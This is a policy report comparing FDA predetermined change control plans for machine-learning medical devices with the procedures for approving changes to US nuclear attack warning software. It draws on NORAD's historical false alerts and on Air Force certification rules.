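# Why medical predetermined change control plans transfer poorly to nuclear attack warning

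## What do medical change plans and nuclear attack warning systems do?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves together with a medical device. It lists changes the manufacturer expects to make later and the tests each change must pass, and a change that passes can reach patients without a new approval. A nuclear attack warning system is the chain of satellites, radars, computers and command posts through which a government learns that missiles are heading for its territory. Makers of medical devices already use machine learning, which means producing software by training it on data, and at least one developer says it has put such software into the US warning system. The two fields have little else in common, but both need to update this software and decide which updates are safe to release. PCCPs give medicine an organised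 way to decide, and how much of it would work for attack warning depends on what the warning system does and what its engineers can check.

### Why a learned model is hard to update

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can, at least in principle, follow them from input to output. If someone changes a rule, a reviewer can read the changed lines and look for other parts of the program that use them. Instead of such lines, a learned model has parameters, a vast set of internal numbers that training adjusts. Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that these numbers hold everything the system has learned, in a form that people generally cannot read as rules.

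Retraining changes many parameters together, and any one of them may affect the model's output on many different inputs. Suppose engineers retrain a missile detector because it keeps mistaking sunlight on high cloud for a rocket plume. The new version may handle clouds well but be unintentionally made slightly worse at detecting a small missile at dawn. Holding part of the model fixed reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers can't find the damage by comparing the two versions' parameters, so they have to test the new version on cases whose right answers they know, and they will learn only about the kinds of case they include. Lin likewise notes that people can recognise bad outputs in general only if they have some ground truth to compare them with.

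The model needs updating because the world around it changes, even though never updating it would avoid all this. In September 2026, the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a missile warning constellation dating from 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space Force is about to start fielding a new generation. A detector tuned to the old sensors would need changing for the new ones, however well it had worked.

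A PCCP deals with such changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA staff review the plan once, as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer then does not need a new submission for each modification it covers. Operators of a warning system have obvious reasons to borrow this approach. They want frequent updates to critical software, and a full review of every retrained version would be slow. A plan also sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has a new version they are keen to release. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use PCCPs for nuclear or other military warning, so this report bases its comparison on separate medical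 and nuclear literatures.

### From satellite to conference

Much of what the public knows about the steps of US attack warning comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on an investigation of two false alerts in June 1980. The equipment has changed a good deal since then, but Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes a broadly similar sequence for the present system.

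Nuclear attack warning starts with infrared satellites, which can detect the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch. The system compares this heat signature with those of missiles it has recorded before. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signatures, so a match needs further checking. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which Hays expects would give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. A warning detector is the software that turns sensor data into a report of a launch or an attack, whether programmers wrote its rules or training produced them.

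Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. They track the missile itself as a solid object, and their data help to show where it is going. In the 1980 sequence, coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and radars in the far north would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. According to Hays, upgraded radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California now do most of this detection and tracking, and another in North Dakota covers the Arctic.

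Dual phenomenology is the deliberate use of two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, usually infrared satellites and radar, to check a warning. Glare that causes a false infrared detection is unlikely to produce a radar track as well. Hart and Goldwater called this arrangement a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the system. They used the term "dual phenomenology" in an unclassified US government document, although Hays writes that it does not occur in any.

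Computers process the data and pass the results to command posts. In 1980 there were four of these, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If the data suggest a threat, or are merely ambiguous, the officers on duty begin a series of formal conferences:

- A **missile display conference** connects the command posts so that duty officers can evaluate the sensor data. It ends when the commander of NORAD judges that a threat to North America is present or absent.
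- A **threat assessment conference** brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They try to determine the nature of the threat and can order first steps to help forces survive, such as getting an airborne command post off the ground.
- A **missile attack conference** brings in all the senior personnel, including the President. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

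Most missile display conferences were routine, and very few alerts went any further. For those that do, Hays describes a series of escalating conferences, the last of which oversees the transmission of nuclear orders if the President gives any. All of this has to happen within the warning time, which Hays puts at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and a few minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine.

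### A launch is not yet an attack

The warning chain performs two tasks that are easy to confuse. Launch detection means deciding whether a missile or rocket has taken off. Attack assessment means deciding whether the launches are an attack on the country the system protects. Hart and Goldwater described a similar process of first identifying a launch and then assessing the threat to North America.

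In March 1980, the US warning system correctly detected missile launches that were not an attack. Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the spread of places where a missile might come down, and US officers convened a threat assessment conference.

In November 1979, someone put simulated data from a training exercise into NORAD's live computer system, and the displays indicated a mass raid when nothing had been launched. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to check information outside that data to see that the warning was false.

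The argument is good, but it assumes that the AI receives the exercise data instead of the sensors' own data. An AI connected directly to the sensors might have noticed the mismatch. Officers noticed a similar mismatch in June 1980, when a faulty chip filled NORAD's outgoing messages with imaginary missiles but the displays fed directly by the sensors showed none. However, a direct connection helps only against errors introduced after the data leave the sensors. It would not have helped with the Soviet exercise, because the sensors were right and the uncertainty was about what the Soviet Union was doing.

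The evidence available for the two judgements differs just as much. Engineers can test launch detection on real launches, because rockets are launched regularly for tests, for space missions and in wars. Albon notes, for example, that the Defense Support Program satellites detected Iraqi missile launches in 1991. The decisive case for attack assessment is a real nuclear attack on the country, and no warning system has ever recorded one.

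### Four terms for judging a detector

The same terms can describe medical screening and missile warning. The base rate is how often an event occurs among the cases, or in the period, that a detector watches. If a program screens 1,000 people for a cancer and ten of them have it, the base rate is ten in 1,000. To know that ten people have the cancer, doctors need a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the true answer for a case. In this example, it might be a laboratory examination of tissue from every person screened.

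The program flags nine of the ten people who have the cancer, so its sensitivity, the share of real events that it reports, is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 people who do not have the cancer, so its false alarm rate is 10% per healthy person. Of the 108 people it flags, nine have the cancer, or one in twelve.

If the same program screens a million people, of whom only ten have the cancer, it still finds nine of them, but it also flags 99,999 healthy people. Only about one flag in 11,000 is then correct. The program is no worse than before, and nearly every flag is false only because the cancer is rarer.

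A warning satellite watches continuously instead of testing individual patients, so it usually makes more sense to state its false alarms per month or per year. As in medicine, there is a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. Developers can usually raise a detector's sensitivity by letting it report fainter signals, but it then reports more things that are not missiles. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without burying its operators in irrelevant information, and called this balance "a continuing problem". A better detector can improve on both measures at once, so engineers have to measure whether an update has done that or has only traded one for the other.

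### What the public knows about machine learning in warning systems

In mid-2025, Lin wrote that it was not publicly known how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Governments intend to keep this information secret.

For China, the public case is an inference from other developments. Gebara (2026), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, described a Chinese policy shift toward launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles before the incoming ones land. That posture requires fast, dependable warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe an increasingly capable Chinese network of satellites and several kinds of radar, whose data are probably combined at joint command posts. Software that combines data has an obvious use in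 such a network, but they add that AI "has not yet been directly associated" with efforts of this kind.

Russia is harder still to judge. Outside analysts have attributed launch on warning to it too, and Su and colleagues cite studies that find broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping humans at the centre of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But we can infer very little from that about the software that processes satellite data. The Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system falsely reported incoming US missiles in 1983, but it would be a guess to say that Russia uses a learned detector today.

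US plans are more open, though vague. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making but keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's nuclear decisions. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke of integrating AI while modernising nuclear command and control, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*. Neither man was talking specifically about warning, and Lin notes that it is still unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information. Hays describes work on using AI to combine sensor data and to distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. He also writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

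One piece of software is already in service. On 23 September 2025, a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software for its infrared warning satellites, part of a programme called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). The developer, SciTec (2025), announced that it was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that the software had greatly increased the system's sensitivity, but gave no figure for false alarms. Space Operations Command, which uses the software, and Space Systems Command, which manages the programme, both published accounts of the delivery, and neither mentioned AI. The claim that the software contains learned components therefore comes only from the company that sells it. "AI/ML" could also mean anything from a filter that cleans up images to a model that decides whether a launch has taken place.

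In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published that same month, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command and control systems, although he thought this likely within a decade. SciTec's announcement a few weeks later is in some tension with that finding. Part of the disagreement may be about what nuclear command includes. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Hays cites, lists detection and warning among its functions, and SciTec's software is part of nuclear command by that definition. Someone who thinks mainly of the points at which people make decisions would not count it.

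Either way, the software will keep changing. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements continuously to the operational system, and in October 2025 it planned four more major deliveries over the following 24 months.

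## How does a medical AI model get permission to change in advance?

If SciTec's warning software were a medical device, each of its four planned deliveries might need a separate application to the FDA. A US manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily do that. The simplest way to avoid repeated applications is to lock the model, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Manufacturers generally do this once they have authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release. But a locked model can still get worse as the hospitals using it change, as the FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. A PCCP lets the manufacturer update the model without applying each time.

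### From a discussion paper to a law

Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. Premarket approval is the most demanding and covers the riskiest devices. In a 510(k) submission, a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Until recently, to make a significant change, a manufacturer had to file a supplement to its premarket approval or a new 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

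In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper proposing PCCPs for software that uses machine learning. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The law covers every type of device, not only those that use AI, as FDA staff noted in a January 2025 webinar.

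Section 515C also limits how far other products can build on changes that the FDA has not reviewed individually. When a manufacturer claims in a 510(k) that its new device is equivalent to one with a PCCP, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports that another edition followed on 18 August 2025. The FDA's summary of that edition describes the same three parts of a plan as before. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* describes the same flowchart, the same number of worked scenarios and the same penalties for departing from a plan. Neither source mentions a change to how the scheme works.

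The guidance only makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it.

### What a manufacturer puts in the plan

The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and why. In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. A plan to retrain the model on more scans of the same type to raise its sensitivity to a stated level could qualify, but a promise to "improve the model" would be too vague.

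The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. It has to say whether people or software will put each update into effect. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but it suggests manufacturers set clear limits on what the software may change.

Suitable changes may include retraining to improve performance on the same type of input, accepting data from new equipment, and adding a limited new input such as the patient's age. A manufacturer may also plan to improve the device for a particular group of patients within the population it already serves.

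All these changes must stay within the device's intended use, the general purpose for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA usually also wants them to stay within the narrower indications for use, which state which condition the device is for and which patients should receive it. For most new indications, FDA staff would find it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective.

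The second part of the plan is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test, release and monitor each change. It has four components.

**Data management** covers how the manufacturer collects new cases, establishes the right answer for each (the reference standard) and stores them. The manufacturer divides the cases into sets for training, tuning and testing the model, and the developers must not have access to the test set while they work on the model. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data and represent the device's intended patients and settings. The manufacturer also has to justify its choice of reference standard. If clinicians supply the answers, it has to explain how many take part, what information they see and how they settle disagreements.

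**Re-training** covers which parts of the model will change and what will trigger a new round of training. The trigger might be a certain amount of new data, or it might be drift. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in what the data mean, that can alter the model's performance.

**Performance evaluation** covers the test design, the statistics and the acceptance criteria, which are the results an updated model must reach before release. The manufacturer compares the new version with the original device and the previous version. It must also check that an improvement in one measure, such as sensitivity, has not caused an unacceptable loss in another.

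These comparisons are easy to get wrong if the test data change along with the model. In an example from Burgon and colleagues, a model scores 0.6 on one set of cases and its retrained version scores 0.8 on a newer set. The retrained model may be better, or the newer cases may be easier. The manufacturer can find out by running the old model on the newer cases. If the old model also scores 0.8, retraining did not improve the score on those cases.

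**Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them about it, and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards. The FDA asks, for example, how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates and whether it has criteria for rolling the device back to an earlier version.

The last part of the plan is the impact assessment. For each change, the manufacturer compares the modified device with the unmodified one, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how its tests will control those risks. It also considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect, since two changes that are harmless separately might cause problems together.

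To authorise a device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA has to be satisfied with every change listed in the plan as well as with the device. If it can't agree with the manufacturer on the plan, it may authorise the device without one. The FDA therefore reviews the changes before they are made, when it can examine how they will be tested but not the test results.

### When an update fails or departs from the plan

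If an update misses an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update. The FDA wants the manufacturer to commit to this explicitly in the protocol. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, the manufacturer could repeat the test until the update passed by luck.

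A manufacturer will probably need a new submission if it wants to make a change that isn't on the list, or to make a listed change by another method. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that recommends settings for a ventilator. The manufacturer has permission to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition, but when it does so, it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission even if the retrained model is excellent, because it didn't evaluate the model by the method the FDA had agreed to.

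Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. If a manufacturer departs from the plan without one, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizing it or seeking an injunction.

### The FDA's patient monitor

The FDA illustrates its guidance with six hypothetical devices. The closest to a warning detector is software that monitors patients in intensive care. It checks signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen for patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable. When it finds one, it sounds an alarm so that staff can act quickly.

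The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan's acceptance criteria are that the false alarm rate must be significantly lower than before and that sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance allowed in an updated model compared with an earlier one.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer has to show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. It tests the new version and measures 89%, but this figure depends partly on which patients were in the test. The update passes if the plausible range is 88% to 90%, but fails if the range is 85% to 93%, because the true sensitivity could then be below 87%. The range is wider when the test includes fewer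 patients who became unstable.

The manufacturer has to show that the update reduces false alarms, but for sensitivity it only has to rule out a loss of three percentage points or more. The update could therefore pass while missing two more emergencies in every hundred. Somebody has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth those extra misses, and the FDA asks manufacturers what clinical considerations went into their criteria. The loss is measured against the original device, which keeps small losses from adding up over a series of updates.

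In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the change and documents it, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. A launch detector whose developers wanted it to identify attacks would be in a similar position. It might use the same data, but it would be making a new claim, and a test of launch detection would not show whether that claim was true.

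### A real update to lung-disease software

IMVARIA's Fibresolve software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and even experts reading the same scans agree only moderately often. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how IMVARIA tested the second version under that plan.

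Version 1 uses only computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath), and combines the outputs of the two models. If the lung measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Specialists from several fields had made each diagnosis together, using follow-up information and, for 284 patients, tissue from surgery. This is a strong reference standard, but doctors turn to surgery mainly when scans are inconclusive, so these patients may have been harder to diagnose than most.

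The updated software had to meet the same fixed targets as the original, which were sensitivity above 30% and a false alarm rate below 20% among patients without IPF. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of ten percentage points. The table gives the results that Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report, with their specificity figures converted to false alarm rates.

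| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| False alarm rate | 13.4% (29 of 217) | 12.0% (26 of 217) | −1.4 points (−3.7 to +0.5) |

Version 2 passed comfortably. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, it lost only 1.2 points of sensitivity, and the plan allowed a loss of ten. It is less certain that version 2 is better than version 1, because the two disagreed about only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

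The margin was generous, because version 1 found 41% of the IPF cases and a true loss of just under ten points would have meant finding almost a quarter fewer patients. The company set the margin in advance, based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, but that doesn't make it strict. The comparison also couldn't have found any difference for 29 patients, about a tenth of the total, because they had no lung measurement and version 2 used version 1's answer for them.

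Testing both versions on the same patients ensures that neither benefits from easier cases. But Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once developers use its results to guide their revisions. IMVARIA did not train version 2 on any of these 300 patients, which removes the most direct form of the problem. Still, the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and the FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent such knowledge from biasing the result.

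### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have taken up the scheme so far. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

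Dabek and colleagues also checked which elements of each plan manufacturers had reported publicly. According to Eglovitch's summary, 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment, while 72% had all four. These percentages don't show how detailed the public versions are. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance required, but it lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets.

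It isn't clear why so few devices have plans. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally obtain one, and concluded that other, unidentified barriers must exist. Many manufacturers may be unable to predict their future changes well enough to list them. The evidence on how PCCPs work in practice comes from a small number of devices over about three years.

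In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the EU's medical device rules, and negotiations continue. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues welcome the idea in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), but note that PCCPs would cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when applying.

### Four conditions behind the scheme

The FDA does not list the conditions a PCCP needs to work, but its recommendations rely on four: known correct answers, enough positive cases, nothing that adapts to defeat the detector, and outcomes that people can observe after release.

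The need for known correct answers comes from the clause on the reference standard, because nobody can calculate a model's sensitivity without knowing which cases were real. The answers don't have to be perfect, but the FDA asks manufacturers how uncertain theirs are and whether the reference standard and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, the test will count some of the model's errors as successes, and the model will look better than it is. In the ventilator example, changing the reference standard was enough to take an otherwise permitted update outside the plan.

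A manufacturer needs enough positive cases to meet the clause on acceptance criteria and statistical tests. With only a handful of real events, it can't rule out a loss of three points, or even ten. In the Fibresolve study, only eight of the patients without a lung measurement had IPF. The software found five of them, a sensitivity of 62.5%, but the confidence interval ran from about 31% to 86%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues declined to draw a formal comparison from so few cases. A medical manufacturer in this position can usually collect more cases because people continue to fall ill, although this may take years for a rare disease.

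The clause on representative test data involves the third condition, that past cases must be sufficiently like future ones for test results to predict performance. The FDA asks how manufacturers will keep their data relevant as equipment, clinical practice, patients and diseases change. But these things don't change in order to defeat the software. A lung disease doesn't start to look different on a scan because a company has released a better detector. The FDA also asks about people who might tamper with the data or attack the device's software, but its recommendations on test data don't address an opponent who leaves the software alone and changes the events it is supposed to detect. Its recommendation to publish performance requirements also makes most sense if no such opponent is reading them.

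The monitoring and rollback clauses depend on outcomes that people can observe after release. If an intensive-care monitor misses a patient who is becoming unstable, staff will usually notice from the patient's condition. The manufacturer can then learn about the miss, compare it with others and withdraw the update if necessary. Medical monitoring often falls short of this, but the outcomes can still be found.

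Observable outcomes also partly make up for weaknesses in the other three conditions. A bad update may pass a test that uses a flawed reference standard, too few cases or patients who are no longer typical, but monitoring gives the manufacturer another chance to catch it. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the evidence a change needs should depend partly on how much harm it could do and how quickly people could reverse it. By that reasoning, a manufacturer can release an update after an imperfect test if somebody is likely to notice a fault and restore the old version before many patients are harmed.

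## How are changes to attack warning software approved today?

The US military already controls changes to its warning software, and a PCCP would have to replace those controls or fit in with them. The controls must keep out bad changes and also stop engineers' tests from disturbing a system that has to stay on. NORAD failed to prevent such a disturbance on 9 November 1979, when its displays falsely showed a mass missile attack.

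### A test that looked like an attack

NORAD was replacing its computers at the time. The new system, 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. According to the report's timetable, the equipment went into operation around September 1979, but testing was due to continue until November 1981. NORAD was therefore testing unfinished software on the same computers it was using to watch for an attack.

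One test included a simulated Soviet missile attack. On 9 November, the simulation appeared on NORAD's regular warning display, and also at the National Military Command Center and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD alerted its interceptor forces and ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The airborne command post from which a President would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board. Five days later, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger".

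The National Security Archive also links this alert to a phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. with news that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the warning a minute before he planned to call the President. The date is doubtful, because a 3 a.m. call would fit well with the June 1980 alert, which Hart and Goldwater say began at 2:26 a.m.

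According to the National Security Archive, the false attack data came from software that was testing the 427M computers and somehow crossed into the regular display. After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

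The two explanations call for different remedies. If someone had loaded the wrong tape, clearer labels and better training might have been enough. But NORAD could not find the route and close it, so the safest course was to take all test software off the live computers.

NORAD's mistake that day was testing software in the wrong place. As far as the public accounts show, it had not released a bad new version. A manufacturer can test a new version of an intensive-care monitor on recorded data in its own offices without setting off an alarm on a ward, but NORAD's developers had no comparable place to work.

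### A second set of computers

NORAD's remedy was a $16 million development and testing facility in Colorado Springs, away from its operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain. The computers there did the same job as the live ones, so developers could test new software, and deliberately overload it, without affecting the warning displays. GAO concluded that an alert like the one in November 1979 should not happen again.

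NORAD had also lacked control over the 427M project as a whole. Eight contractors worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. GAO blamed delays of about five years on this arrangement and on an order to use unsuitable standard computers. NORAD took over the remaining contracts in September 1979.

A copy of the computers doesn't reproduce the whole warning system, though, and engineers sometimes have to test the computers together with the sensors and communication lines. Such tests went wrong twice in two days in March 1980, according to two declassified memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), one from the Joint Staff and the other from William Perry, the Under Secretary of Defense for research and engineering.

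On 5 March, engineers were testing a new radar not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly, but in the next, the radar's computer processed a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. Officers there recognised the error immediately.

The following day, NORAD tested the path that satellite data took to the command posts. It had told all participants 72 hours in advance, switched on lights to show that a test was running, and opened a voice line to everyone who would receive the data. Two hours into the test, a ground station in Australia sent test data as if it were real because a switch was in the wrong position. The people on the line learned of the problem at once, and no forces reacted.

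The memos differ on who made the error. According to the Joint Staff's memo, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly. Perry wrote that an operator at Buckley, the satellite base in Colorado, had made a mistake and the Australian station had received the wrong order. Perry's account may be more reliable, because the Joint Staff's memo was only a draft. An aide advised the Chairman not to send it, saying it was badly written and added nothing to Perry's.

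The off-site facility could not have prevented this error, because the test needed the real ground station and communication lines. The advance notice kept the error harmless. But officers who have been told to expect test data may be slower to believe a real warning that arrives during the test.

Simulated attacks were still routine decades later. In 2017, a radar squadron in North Dakota had permission to run a "Mass Raid tape" every other Wednesday to verify and analyse its system, according to the 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017).

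### Boards that control the warning system

The Pentagon calls the whole warning network the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system. Commanders protect it through configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of its hardware, software and connections, and letting nobody change them without approval.

US Strategic Command described its part in approving changes in an instruction of September 2011, which it later released with redactions. According to Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), one office at the command was responsible for "strict control" of the warning system's architecture and operating procedures, partly through configuration control boards. Another office certified satellite data for use in warning.

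These boards face a difficulty that the FDA rarely does, because the same satellites and ground station serve two groups of users with different needs. Commanders in a region such as the Middle East need to hear about short-range missiles within moments, and they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For strategic warning, which covers attacks on North America, the command's instruction left "little room for error". A single acceptance criterion would not suit both groups, because an update that reported faint launches sooner but raised more false alarms might be better for the regional commanders but worse for NORAD.

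The detailed rules for the boards are in other documents. The 21st Space Wing lists two, one from NORAD and one from Strategic Command, both dated 2011 and with "Change Control Management and Test Control" in their titles. Neither appears to be public. The titles suggest that commanders manage changes and tests together, which would make sense after test data caused a false alarm in 1979. Outsiders do not know who sits on the boards, what evidence they ask for or how often they refuse a change.

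More is public about what happens at a radar site. Under the wing's 2017 rules, anyone who wanted to test newly installed software normally filled in a worksheet listing the test's procedures, objectives, people and equipment. For some kinds of test, outside testers had to send the worksheet to the site at least six weeks ahead. The squadron commander, or an officer acting for the commander, decided whether the unit would take part.

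On the day of the test, the testers had to contact the site's test manager at least an hour before the start, or the site would cancel the test. The site then asked the responsible command centre for approval 30 minutes before the start and again five minutes before. The command centre could put the work on hold if a real event was under way. The wing's first priority in scheduling was to keep full missile warning coverage.

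Officers on watch also had to know about changes. Hart and Goldwater noted that, in 1979 and 1980, these officers held routine missile display conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual data.

All these steps help a site test new software without missing real missiles or raising false alarms, but they don't establish whether the software is good enough. The wing's instruction contains nothing like the acceptance criteria in a PCCP. The boards may well apply such criteria, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

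The organisations have also changed since these rules came out. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) assigns the warning radars and satellites to a Space Force unit called Space Delta 4, and their data go to NORAD and to warning centres under US Space Command. Space Systems Command develops and maintains the satellites and ground systems. It is not public which of these organisations now gives final approval to a new version of a warning detector.

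The squadron that operates the satellites has to integrate new software such as FORGE. Its backup control station, at another base in Colorado, has the same hardware and software as the main one. The backup is useful if the main station loses power, but it would have the same fault if operators installed a faulty update at both. A second squadron at the main base tests experimental ways of detecting new missile threats. Developers could try a new detector with that squadron before anyone depended on the results, but the directive contains no procedure for moving software between the squadrons.

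### How the Air Force certifies nuclear weapon software

The Air Force publishes much more about how it approves changes to nuclear weapon systems themselves. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last revised March 2026) describes the procedure.

A programme manager who wants to modify certified equipment or software first writes a statement describing the change and its possible effects on certification. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends this statement to the offices responsible for each part of the certification process. If they decide no certification work is necessary, the manager receives a letter confirming this. Otherwise, the manager and these offices agree on a Certification Requirements Plan, which lists the necessary tests, analyses and documents. When the manager has completed everything in the plan, the Center's commander signs a summary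 letter. Units in the field may then receive the modified item, but only through a formal technical order.

Like a PCCP, a Certification Requirements Plan specifies the tests before anyone runs them. But the manager has to prepare one for each modification that affects certification, and can update it as the programme changes. A PCCP covers a series of future changes and is harder to alter.

The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, last amended August 2022) sets the rules on how quickly software may change. They apply most strictly to "nuclear critical" software, which handles signals for arming or launching a weapon, among other functions. Many software companies practise continuous delivery, releasing each small update as soon as it passes largely automated tests. The Air Force forbids this for nuclear critical software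 because updates would reach operational units without a check by an organisation independent of the developer. It also refuses to certify components one at a time, because components that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

The manual offers something close to a PCCP for the rest of a weapon system's software. The Air Force Safety Center and the independent organisation first examine the system's design and how the programme office will release updates. If they are satisfied, the office can make regular updates without a new certification for each one, but it must run automated tests on every release. The Safety Center can also order new checks of the critical software once enough changes have accumulated around it, even if the critical software itself has not changed.

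The safety of this arrangement comes from isolation, which limits its use as a model for warning detectors. Data may pass from the critical software to the frequently updated software, but not back. The required tests concentrate on the interfaces between the two, to make sure an update can't disturb the critical software. An update could pass all these tests and still work badly, which is tolerable in a weapon system because nothing critical relies on the updated software.

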